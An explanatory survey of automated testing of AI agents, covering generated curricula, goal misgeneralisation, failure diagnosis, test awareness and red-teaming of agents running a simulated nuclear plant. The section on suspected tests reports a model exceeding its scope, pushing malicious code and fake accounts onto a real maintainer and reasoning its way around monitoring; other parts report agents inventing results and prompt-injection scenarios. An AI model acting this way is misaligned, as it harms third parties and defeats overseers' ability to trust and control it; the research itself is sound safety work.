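If β is 10, for example, the generator's reward is 1 for a batch with five successes in ten, 0.90 for a batch with four, and 0.08 for a batch with none or ten. GenEnv weights batches in proportion to exp(reward), so the batch with five successes would count only about 10% more than the batch with four. At this setting, the 40–60% filter would shape the curriculum more than the weighting would.

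The loop depends heavily on the checks in step 1. If the generator writes wrong reference answers for half the tasks in a batch, an agent that solves every task will appear to succeed half the time, and the generator will earn the highest reward. GenEnv requires runs to be well formed and checkable, but this doesn't guarantee that the reference answers are right.

During training, the agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% to between about 40% and 60%, where it mostly stayed. The average length of the required responses grew by 49%, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the tasks became harder. Length is a rough measure of difficulty, though, since a long answer can be easy to write.

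The table compares the trained agent with the original model on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank | Using tools | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that need several steps | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 14.3 | 16.6 |

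The ALFWorld and BFCL scores measure each step or turn separately, so they don't show how often the agent would finish a whole task. The agent was trained on an ordinary dataset as well as generated tasks, so its gains over the original model don't all come from the curriculum.

GenEnv scored 0.458 on validation tasks from BFCL. An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.438 with about 3.3 times as much synthetic data. GenEnv also scored 12.3% higher than a version whose generator wrote new tasks every round but never learned from the results. The second comparison is better evidence that adjusting difficulty helps, because both versions had a steady supply of new tasks.

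All these results measure capability, not safety, since none of the five benchmarks counts injuries or damage. An agent that carries out more instructions may also carry out more of the dangerous ones, as happened with the robot model trained on hazard-free scenes in LBJ-Bench.

### Building a path to tasks the agent never solves

A generator that aims for 50% success has no reason to keep a task that the agent always fails, even if the task matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, sort the training tasks of customer-service agents into three groups and treat each differently:

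- If every attempt succeeds, a language model writes a harder variant that tests the same rule.
- If at least two full groups of attempts contain no success, it finds the step at which the agent fails and writes an easier task around that step.
- If only some attempts succeed, it groups the failures into failure modes and writes new tasks for each.

A fourth process writes tasks for company rules that no training task has used yet.

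In one case, a bank customer had locked a debit card by entering the wrong PIN. The agent had to refuse to unlock the card, then close it and order a replacement, but it wrongly told the customer that fast delivery and a premium design were free. An easier version of the task asked only for the replacement card. Once the agent masters a task like this, it is given harder variants that are progressively closer to the original.

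SENTINEL also checks its tasks more strictly than GenEnv does. Before accepting a task, it runs the expected actions in the simulated bank or shop, and a separate language model then checks that the company's rules allow only one correct outcome. These checks help filter out invalid tasks, although the reviewing model can make mistakes.

In simulated banking, shopping and airline services, SENTINEL raised success rates by 2.5 to 5 percentage points more than GRPO on a fixed set of tasks did. The largest model's success rate in banking rose from 25.0% to 60.8%, but ordinary GRPO after the same initial training on examples would have brought it to about 55.8%. SENTINEL therefore accounted for only about 5 of the 35.8 points gained.

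### Regret and the pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can have a high average success rate even though it has learned the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in an unfamiliar situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

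Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can miss this. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes, rewards range from 0 to 1, and training stops when the agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training can stop without correcting it. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same mouse may fail every time.

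The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means making the largest regret as small as possible. Under this objective, the generator can present only the mazes in which the cheese is outside the corner. If the corner-seeking mouse gets nothing there, its regret is close to 1, far above a limit of 0.01. More generally, any agent within ε of the minimax-regret optimum comes within ε of the best average reward for any mixture of the scenarios. This guarantee holds when the agent can observe which scenario it is in, and is weaker when important facts are hidden.

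Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to find the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. They varied the share of revealing scenarios, in which the intended and wrong goals require different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

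With random sampling, the agents learned the wrong goal unless revealing scenarios made up about 10% of training in the first and third worlds, or 1% in the second. In the first world, every regret-based method succeeded when these scenarios made up 1% of training, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the highest possible reward did best, and was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 in 100,000 training scenarios was revealing.

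Knowing the exact highest possible reward made a big difference. ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the world of keys and chests when it estimated this reward from past attempts. Agents there rarely achieved a high reward by chance in the revealing scenarios, so the estimates were too low.

The theory also requires that the reward be correct in the rare scenarios and that the generator be able to produce them. If a failure check rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the curriculum will teach it the wrong goal more efficiently. Replay alone cannot repeat a scenario that random sampling has never produced, but ACCEL prevented the problem even when it started with no revealing scenarios, as long as its edits could create them. The experiments used small worlds and agents trained from scratch, so it's unclear how well the results apply to language models, which already have goals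 and habits from earlier training.

### The difficulty of estimating regret

PAIRED's antagonist makes a poor yardstick early in training. If it fails in a solvable scenario as often as the learner does, the gap is zero and the scenario looks impossible. Two cheaper estimates, common in replay methods, rely on the learner's own prediction of its reward:

- Positive value loss measures how much better than predicted a run went, and ignores disappointments.
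- Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted reward from the highest reward that the learner has ever achieved in the scenario.

Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates on 2,500 scenarios and found that neither reliably picked out the ones the learner could sometimes solve. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas a measure of regret should generally fall. As a result, the learners spent much of their training on scenarios they had already mastered.

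Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that both estimates tend to overlook the hardest scenarios. Suppose the robot has earned nothing in a solvable scenario except on one attempt, when it earned 0.2. On its next attempt, it predicts a reward of 0.8 but fails and earns nothing. Its true regret is 1. Positive value loss is about zero because the result was worse than predicted, and maximum Monte Carlo starts at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

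Their own estimate, maximised negative advantage, instead scores a scenario by how much worse a run turned out than it looked at its most promising point, which gives about 0.8 in this case. But a learner's overconfidence may lead to high scores for impossible scenarios too, so the method assigns zero to any scenario the learner has never solved. That rule also removes solvable scenarios that are still beyond the learner, such as the one with the running child.

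The new estimate worked well in mazes where some goals lay behind a locked door. Few random mazes required the key, but those that did were the hardest. Replay did extremely poorly with either older estimate, and learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score based only on the final outcome leaves out useful information from earlier in the run. Replay improved greatly with the new estimate. A trained generator that built each maze as the learner explored it did better still, but training took about four times as long.

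Another approach is to estimate more components of regret. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) divide regret into errors in the predicted value, lost immediate reward and lost future reward. They argue that positive value loss covers only the first, and add a measure of how badly a model of the world predicts the next state. They also favour scenarios that help the learner with other scenarios. With both additions, their method solved 22% more test mazes than ACCEL after the same number of updates, but took 6% more training time.

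Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid estimating regret altogether. They make a trial update to the learner after one scenario and measure how far its internal parameters move. For a single small step of size α in the direction that most improves the reward, the improvement is approximately

(1/α) × ‖new parameters − old parameters‖².

PACE averaged 0.964 over the middle half of its results in unfamiliar mazes, compared with 0.808 for the best rival method. However, a large update isn't always a good one, because a faulty failure check can move the parameters as much as a correct one, and the formula would count both as progress.

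Even a perfect estimate of regret can lead to a poor curriculum. Suppose a cup is in one of two identical cupboards and the robot may open only one. An agent that knew where the cup was would always succeed, but the robot can only guess, so its regret stays at 0.5. A generator that maximises regret will choose this scenario over one where the robot's regret is 0.3 and practice would reduce it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this stagnation, because learning stops although the agent could still improve in other scenarios.

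### Failures that occur once in 10,000 runs

A curriculum that aims for 50% success is efficient while an agent is learning a skill, but it can neglect the rare failures that matter most for safety. If the household robot fails once in 10,000 runs, its learnability is

0.9999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001,

which is 2,500 times smaller than for a half-solved scenario. A batch of ten runs would contain no failures 99.9% of the time. GenEnv would leave such a batch out of its generator's training, and SENTINEL would classify the task as mastered, though it would then at least try a harder variant.

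The right response depends on why the failure is rare. The robot may always fail under one combination of conditions, such as a dark kitchen, a slippery table and a bump, that occurs once in 10,000 runs. The developer can use a guided search to find this combination and make it a separate scenario. The robot's success rate there is 0 instead of almost 1, so learnability is still zero, but regret is 1 if the scenario is solvable. The developer can then make the table less slippery until the robot sometimes succeeds, and gradually return it to its original slipperiness.

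Alternatively, the robot may fail once in 10,000 runs of the same ordinary scenario, because a language model's choices vary. Regret is then only 0.0001 too. The developer can look for harder variants that provoke the same mistake more often, or make the reward reflect the harm. If a success scores 1 and an injury scores −1,000, the robot's average reward is about 0.9 and its regret about 0.1, a thousand times higher than before. But the program can't estimate this regret until an injury occurs, which takes 10,000 runs on average.

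So and colleagues show how training on a mixture of scenarios can help with rare conditions. Their method, which trains controllers rather than language models, draws scenarios from three sources: the original distribution, scenarios that no version of the controller seems to have handled safely yet, and scenarios known to be solvable that the current controller handles badly. The method classifies a scenario as solvable after one safe run, but never classifies one as impossible based on failures alone, because a better controller might succeed. This reasoning requires a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result.

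In one test, a car could avoid a crash only by overtaking through a narrow gap, a situation that arose extremely rarely in random sampling. The mixture gave the car far more practice at this than a rival curriculum did, and only the car trained on the mixture stayed safe. When the researchers removed the search for unsolved scenarios, the controller could handle far fewer conditions. When they removed the rehearsal of known weaknesses, training became unstable and the controller could no longer handle some of the easier conditions.

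Mitsides and colleagues likewise reserve a fixed 20% of training for the complex survival game their agent must ultimately play. A language model writes practice worlds for much of the rest. A developer of the household robot could combine these ideas as follows. The training shares are illustrative, and the best ones would depend on the agent.

| Share of training | Scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
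| 20% | Drawn as often as they occur in real homes | Keeps the robot good at ordinary work |
| 40% | Solved about half the time | Teaches new skills quickly |
| 20% | Rare or severe failures found by search, including those since corrected | Prevents old failures from returning |
| 10% | Easier versions of scenarios the robot has never solved | Provides first successes to learn from |
| 10% | Conditions not yet tried | Finds new weaknesses |

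If the search has found 100 rare failures that each occur naturally once in 10,000 runs, each gets about 20 runs in every 10,000 during training. This extra practice can make the robot worse at ordinary tasks when it can't tell which situation it is in. If slippery tables are common in training but rare in homes, and they look the same as dry ones, the robot may learn to put down every cup very slowly. The developer therefore has to test the robot on ordinary tasks as well as rare failures, and raise the share of ordinary runs if it becomes too cautious.

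## Does a failed test show a fault in the agent's reasoning?

Suppose the household robot receives the instruction "put the cup on the table" and the failure check detects the cup on the floor. This failed run belongs to a failure mode only if the same error recurs in other scenarios, for example whenever the table is the same colour as the floor. A developer who mistakes a single failed run for a failure mode may spend weeks correcting an error that the agent doesn't repeat.

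At least six explanations can fit the same failed run:

| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is unsolvable | The table is too high for the robot's arm | Look for any solution that passes |
| The failure check is wrong | The check requires the exact centre of the table, but the instruction doesn't | Compare the check with the instruction |
| An event is unrealistic | A chair passes through a wall and hits the robot | Apply a validity constraint |
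| The agent lacked information | The table is wet, but no camera can show it | Reconstruct what the agent had seen before it acted |
| Chance | The robot usually succeeds in exactly this scenario | Repeat the run |
| The agent has a recurring error | The robot misjudges edges of a certain colour | Try new scenarios with the same condition |

Some generators rule out part of this list in advance. StressSim, for example, excludes conversations in which the simulated customer withholds necessary facts.

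Testers can easily underestimate the role of chance after a large search. If an agent fails in 5% of runs whatever the scenario, running 200 scenarios once each will produce about ten failures. A reader could probably find a plausible cause in each of the ten records, but nine or ten of the scenarios would probably pass if rerun. A 5% failure rate may still be dangerous, but the details of the ten scenarios don't explain it.

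### Ruling out a broken test

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a system that checks the test before it looks for a fault in the agent. It starts with a benchmark task that the agent has failed. A language model builds a new version of the task, complete with files, an instruction, a failure check and a reference solution, which is a worked answer that ought to pass. The system accepts this version only if it meets three conditions:

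1. The reference solution passes, so the task is solvable.
2. Doing nothing fails, so the check doesn't pass every run.
3. A reviewer finds no shortcuts, missing requirements or leaked answers. The reviewer is a separate session of the language model that can read the files but not change them.

Suppose the task is to calculate a total and save it in a report, and the check tests only whether the report exists. The reference solution passes and doing nothing fails, so the first two conditions hold. But an agent that saves an empty file would also pass, and only the reviewer can catch this defect.

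Such defects were common. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed the first two conditions, and the reviewer rejected another 638. In 565 rounds the reviewer found a shortcut that earned a pass, in 323 a check that didn't test the requested outcome, and in 255 a requirement missing from the instruction. Some rounds had several defects. Of these defects, a missing requirement is the most likely to make a competent agent look faulty, because the agent can follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

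When Huang and colleagues inspected 20 accepted tasks by hand, they found one with a wrong expected answer and five others with an ambiguous output format, such as a check that required exact spacing the instruction never specified. The sample is small, but a developer would be wise to read the instruction and the check before changing an agent that fails a test. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built and reviewed the tasks, so in review it may have missed the kinds of mistake it tends to make when building them.

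For nine tasks that every tested agent had failed, Huang and colleagues reran the reference solution, and it passed each time, so those tasks were difficult but possible.

### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

When an agent fails a valid test, a language model reads the record of the run and proposes which action was wrong or missing, where the error occurred, what condition triggered it, and what the agent should have done. For example, an agent might calculate the right total and then stop without saving the report. The suspected trigger is a task that requires saving a file after a calculation, but the agent may instead have run out of time because this particular spreadsheet was so awkward.

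To check whether a failure reflects a fault in the agent's reasoning, ProbeAgent builds sibling tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change the context. If the original task was to analyse a table, a sibling might ask for a database query and a file in a different format. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a language-model judge decides whether the same error has recurred. A wrong total or a failed attempt to save the file doesn't count as a recurrence.

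ProbeAgent classes an error as the agent's own behaviour only if it has tested at least three siblings and the error recurred in at least two thirds of them. The system proposed 239 explanations in this experiment and had the budget to test 119, with these results:

| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurred | Classification | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | At least two thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 |
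| Three or more | Some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 |
| Three or more | None | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three | Any number | Unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about a fifth met the rule and half didn't recur at all. All 94 had seemed plausible to a capable model that had read the record and the check's feedback. A plausible explanation of a single failure is therefore weak evidence of a lasting fault.

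The rule itself is approximate. A sibling counts if the error appears in any of its runs, so an occasional error can qualify. Suppose the agent makes the error in 30% of runs, independently of the context. The chance of seeing it at least once in three runs is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

and the chance that at least two of three siblings count is about 73%. If the agent makes the error in 10% of runs, it will meet the rule only 18% of the time, and 39% of the time it will appear in no sibling. ProbeAgent would then label a real but infrequent error "task-specific".

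Sibling tasks also can't show that the suspected trigger causes the error, because they all contain the trigger. An agent that tends to stop early in every kind of task will stop early in these too. A developer could check whether the trigger is the cause by running matching tasks without it, such as one that asks for the total in a chat message instead of a file.

### From explained failures to failure modes

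Huang and colleagues ran their search on 22 configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that manages its context, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. The search collected 1,244 explained failures. One run can contain several errors, so this count differs from the number of failed runs.

The system then grouped failures that appeared to have the same cause. It compared the wording of the explanations, asked a judge about unclear pairs, and split groups whose members were not similar enough. This produced 565 groups. For 536 of them, the system could write a description that fitted every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

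These descriptions distinguish errors that look the same from the outside. In an analysis of 961 of the failures, a broad category called "incomplete" contained 264 failures from 163 groups. Some agents planned a tool call but never made it. Others kept researching until the run ended and never created the requested file. A reminder to save the file might help with the second error but not the first.

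Two people checked 30 failures, each paired once with its own description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the correct pairings and rejected 83.3% of the incorrect ones. This is good evidence that the descriptions match what happened in the runs, but they didn't test whether the errors would happen again.

For most groups of failures, nobody knows whether the agent's reasoning was at fault. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure, so they don't yet qualify as failure modes. Only 27 contain failures from more than one configuration. Sibling tests gave evidence of a recurring agent behaviour in 33 groups, but 404 groups had no linked sibling test. The 536 descriptions are best treated as candidate failure modes.

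The number of failures found also does not measure an agent's reliability. The search found 55 failures for Claude Opus 5 and 11 for the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it generated different tasks for each. When both attempted the same tasks, 18 runs each, the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

The harness can also cause failures. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time in 46% of its runs with one harness, compared with 12–13% with three others. The tasks differed here too, so the comparison is rough. Still, a change of harness might prevent some failures that look like poor planning by the model.

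### Did the agent have the evidence?

An agent can make the same error in every sibling scenario and still have reasoned sensibly from the information it had. In SSCBench's airline example, a booking tool falsely reports that a change succeeded. An agent that passes this report on to the customer has ignored contrary evidence only if it had already read the unchanged reservation.

He and colleagues count evidence against a false report only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the report, concerns the same booking and request, and is independent of the planted fault. It must also be enough to contradict the report when combined with what the agent already knows. A copy of the reservation from before the attempted change wouldn't qualify, because it can't show whether the change took effect.

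The whole study covers 1,191 runs with planted faults, using five agents and four kinds of fault. The 101 airline runs in which the agent relied on the false report divide as follows:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it relied on the false report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

The agent saw the contrary evidence in 44 of these runs, but it saw it before acting in only 17, and only those 17 clearly show an agent acting against the evidence. The other 84 show, at most, that the agent should have checked. Whether failing to check is a fault depends on the stakes, since rereading a record after every success message takes time and most such messages are true. Those 84 runs also need a different fix, and a developer could make the software reread the record automatically.

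In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the result, and it relied on the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the reservation in 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. Because DeepSeek had no evidence against the report, we can't tell from its 100% failure rate how it would treat such evidence.

Tool design also affects whether agents look for evidence. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent obtained timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none. The number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

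Another fault tested in the study gives much stronger evidence of poor reasoning. The tool returned a booking with the return date moved earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight date in the same record. The agents could have detected the error from that one reply, but they relied on the false date in all 149 runs. When a record gave the wrong payment type next to an identifier that contradicted it, they relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

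### Changing one tool reply

A tester can also isolate the cause of a failure by repeating a run with a single event changed. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, do this for agents that use tools:

1. Run the agent normally and record every tool reply.
2. Run it again with the recorded replies, but change one of them.
3. Compare the two runs and find the first point at which they differ.
4. Add a possible fix, repeat the same fault, and see whether the agent now passes.

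If the agent makes a call that has no recorded reply, AgentCheck can send it to the real tool. The new replies may also influence the result, so the comparison is most reliable before the runs diverge.

The test set has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four of the faults are tool errors, such as a timeout or denied permission. Four are bad data: an outdated value, two conflicting values, an answer to the wrong question, and an empty reply. The other four are malicious content, such as a hidden instruction to send a user's data elsewhere. The table shows how many scenarios each agent passed.

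| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Malicious content (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Bad data accounts for 105 of the 137 failures. In these cases, the agent usually gave a confident answer based on the tool's wrong reply, without crashing or reporting a problem. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented it as current, although the reply included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

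The three agents could see the year, so they had evidence that the figure was wrong, as with the impossible return date. An empty reply is harder to interpret, because a search can return nothing for good reasons. Most of these agents are also well behind current models. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

A fix can make an agent pass a test without improving the agent. In one run, a schedule-checking tool timed out, and Llama told the user that the schedule was valid anyway. Mazumder and Lia then added a program that retries a call after a timeout. The tool responded on the second attempt, and Llama passed. Across the ten timeout scenarios, this fix raised passes from three to ten.

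The whole system is now safer against brief timeouts. But the added program keeps the timeout from reaching Llama, so the test doesn't establish whether Llama would still invent a result. If the tool stayed unavailable, the old failure would probably return. Repeating calls didn't help with outdated data, where passes went from four to three. A difference that small is probably noise, since Llama without any fix passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 in the baseline for this experiment.

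### When the agent suspects a test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in a simulator as it would elsewhere. An agent that recognises a test may be unusually careful because it expects to be judged, or it may take a dangerous action because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

A failed test does not always show a fault in the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers told the company's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

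In another incident, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

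During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". One explanation is that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work, so they edited the summary from just before a key step. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying all tool replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

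With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but left its actions almost unchanged until the summary contained an explicit prohibition, which suggests that an honest mistake was not the whole cause of the attacks. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

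The replays could not show why training had produced this behaviour, which would require detailed information about the training. They also do not measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. The replays were themselves simulations, and some models may have realised this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyse, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

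When a model has recognised that it is being tested, a pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a failure deserves more weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because some models also describe real situations as simulated.

### What written reasoning can show

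Many models write out their reasoning before they act. When a model fails, this text sometimes contains a clear mistake, but it can also leave out considerations that matter. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, there is no direct sign of whether the model failed to recognise the danger or recognised it without writing about it. The answers to direct questions suggest that the models were often able to recognise it.

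A model's action may not depend on the reasons it writes down. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

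Honest confusion would probably produce errors in both directions. Errors that all point one way suggest, but don't prove, motivated reasoning, in which the model argues for a course of action it is already pursuing. Such reasoning can also make misconduct harder to detect from what the model writes. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident that Anthropic analysed, in which the company's monitoring program would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified it.

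Using another model to read the record doesn't solve the problem. He and colleagues tested several automated diagnostic methods on SSCBench runs that people had labelled. One of the better methods found 82% of the runs in which an agent had relied on false information, but it located the exact step where the agent first did so in only 45 of 88. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had encountered the planted fault but hadn't relied on it.

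An agent's written reason is more useful when the tester treats it as a prediction to check. Suppose the household robot swings its arm across the kitchen and writes in its reasoning that the child was out of reach. The tester can rerun the scene with the child within reach. If the robot still swings its arm, the child's distance did not control the movement. If it stops, the result supports the stated reason, but moving the child also changes the camera image, so the tester should try several positions and several kitchens before accepting that reason.

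## What has automated testing found in control rooms and vehicles?

A nuclear control room is convenient for testing agents because engineers have already defined what counts as an unsafe state. A plant must maintain a few critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core, and losing any of them is a serious failure. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used six of these functions to check for failure while an automated attacker tried to mislead language models running a simulated plant.

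### A simulated nuclear plant

The tested agent is a team of five operators, all run by the same model. One commands the team, one looks after the reactor, one looks after the turbine, one does minor jobs around the plant, and one gives independent safety advice. The plant is a simple program with 14 measurements, such as coolant pressure, and 11 subsystems. At every step, it rates each safety function as intact, degraded or lost:

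- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- disposal of that heat
- integrity of the cooling circuit
- integrity of the containment building
- control of radioactivity

A session counts as a failure as soon as the plant loses one function. The check uses the simulator's state, as in the aircraft tests of ACAS X, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

The searcher is another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. For up to ten turns, it sends the team a message, receives a short summary of the effects, and uses the summary to write the next message. It cannot operate the plant itself. Fixed rules block some of the operators' actions, and a program that stands in for a human supervisor must approve others.

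To compare four models, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against each.

| Model | Sessions that ended with a function lost | Share | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |

Fifty sessions, about a third, defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap. They calculate that a panel of all four, each able to veto any action, would have stopped all 50 attacks. They call this an upper bound because a real panel would be slower and more expensive, and an attacker could target its weakest member.

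The evidence that the models have separate weaknesses is weaker than it appears. If each model failed at random at its own rate, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and exactly one would fail in about 46 of those. The actual figures were 50 and 37, so the failures overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. All four models would be expected to fail in only 0.02 sessions, so it isn't surprising that this never happened. Each model was also tested on each session only once, so it's unclear which failures would recur.

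It would also help to run the plant without an attacker. In 94 of the 149 sessions, a small coolant leak weakens the cooling circuit even if nobody interferes, and unattacked runs would show how many of the losses in those sessions the attacks caused.

### Replayed and fresh attacks

Replaying fixed sessions makes the comparison fairer because every model faces the same messages, but the attacker can no longer adapt. The fifth message in a recording responds to what an earlier team did after the fourth. If the new team does something else, the message may no longer fit, and the attacker can't exploit any new mistake. A replay can therefore reveal a weakness but can't measure how badly a model would do against an attack designed for it. Some of the recordings also came from attacks on one model, so they may suit that model's weaknesses better than the others'.

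Lee and colleagues also ran fresh attacks on two of the models, with 574 sessions each. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of its sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Both rates are much higher than in the replay, where Claude Haiku had the lower rate of the two.

Adaptation is a possible reason, but so is the way the researchers selected recordings for the replay. They kept only sessions with at least three messages from the attacker. A session ends when the plant loses a function, so this rule removed every attack that succeeded with its first or second message. The replay also includes no sessions from one of the eight combinations of starting condition and safeguards.

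*CART* (2026) describes a system that uses each test to help choose the next. The system found more failures than a fixed set of tests in every model tested both ways, which is further evidence that adaptation matters. The difference was largest for agents. Neither kind of test estimates how often a model will fail in use.

### Safeguards that depend on the model

Lee and colleagues also used the fresh attacks to test ten optional safeguards, such as requiring a second operator to agree to important actions or the team to cite a procedure. They switched all ten on or off, with and without the safety adviser. Each percentage in the table is the share of sessions, out of about 72, in which the plant lost a safety function.

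| Starting condition | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, safeguards off | GPT-5.4 mini, safeguards on | Claude Haiku 4.5, safeguards off | Claude Haiku 4.5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Normal operation | No | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Small coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Small coolant leak | No | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

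Averaged over all four rows, the safeguards lowered GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude Haiku's from 36.4% to 38.5%. The contrast is largest in the first row, where GPT-5.4 mini's failures fell from 13 to 1 and Claude Haiku's rose from 24 to 31. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise easily could be. The results are fairly good evidence that the same safeguards can help one model more than another, but only weak evidence that they made Claude Haiku less safe. Lee and colleagues also caution that the largest effect comes from a single configuration and a single random seed.

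They plausibly suggest that the difference may have arisen because Claude Haiku more often gave harmful instructions in ordinary prose. The safeguards act on formal requests and citations, and did not recognise these instructions. The adviser also differed because it runs on the same model as the rest of the team, and Claude Haiku's adviser approved many harmful requests that GPT-5.4 mini's rejected.

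Results from a simulated chemical plant give another reason to be cautious about safeguards that are themselves language models. In *OperAItor* (2026), agents respond to faults in a process that makes acetone, with no attacker. When a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ran the plant with no checks on its actions, 13 scenarios ended with the plant stopping. Fixed rules about which actions were allowed reduced this to 7, but a language-model judge increased it to 15.

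### Restoring power after a fault

Power grids have well-understood physical limits, so a program can generate the scenarios and check the results. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small language models on reconnecting customers after a fault. Protective equipment has cut off the damaged section, leaving some customers beyond it without power even though their own lines work. The agent can reconnect them by closing switches to neighbouring lines, but the extra demand can overload a line that is already heavily loaded.

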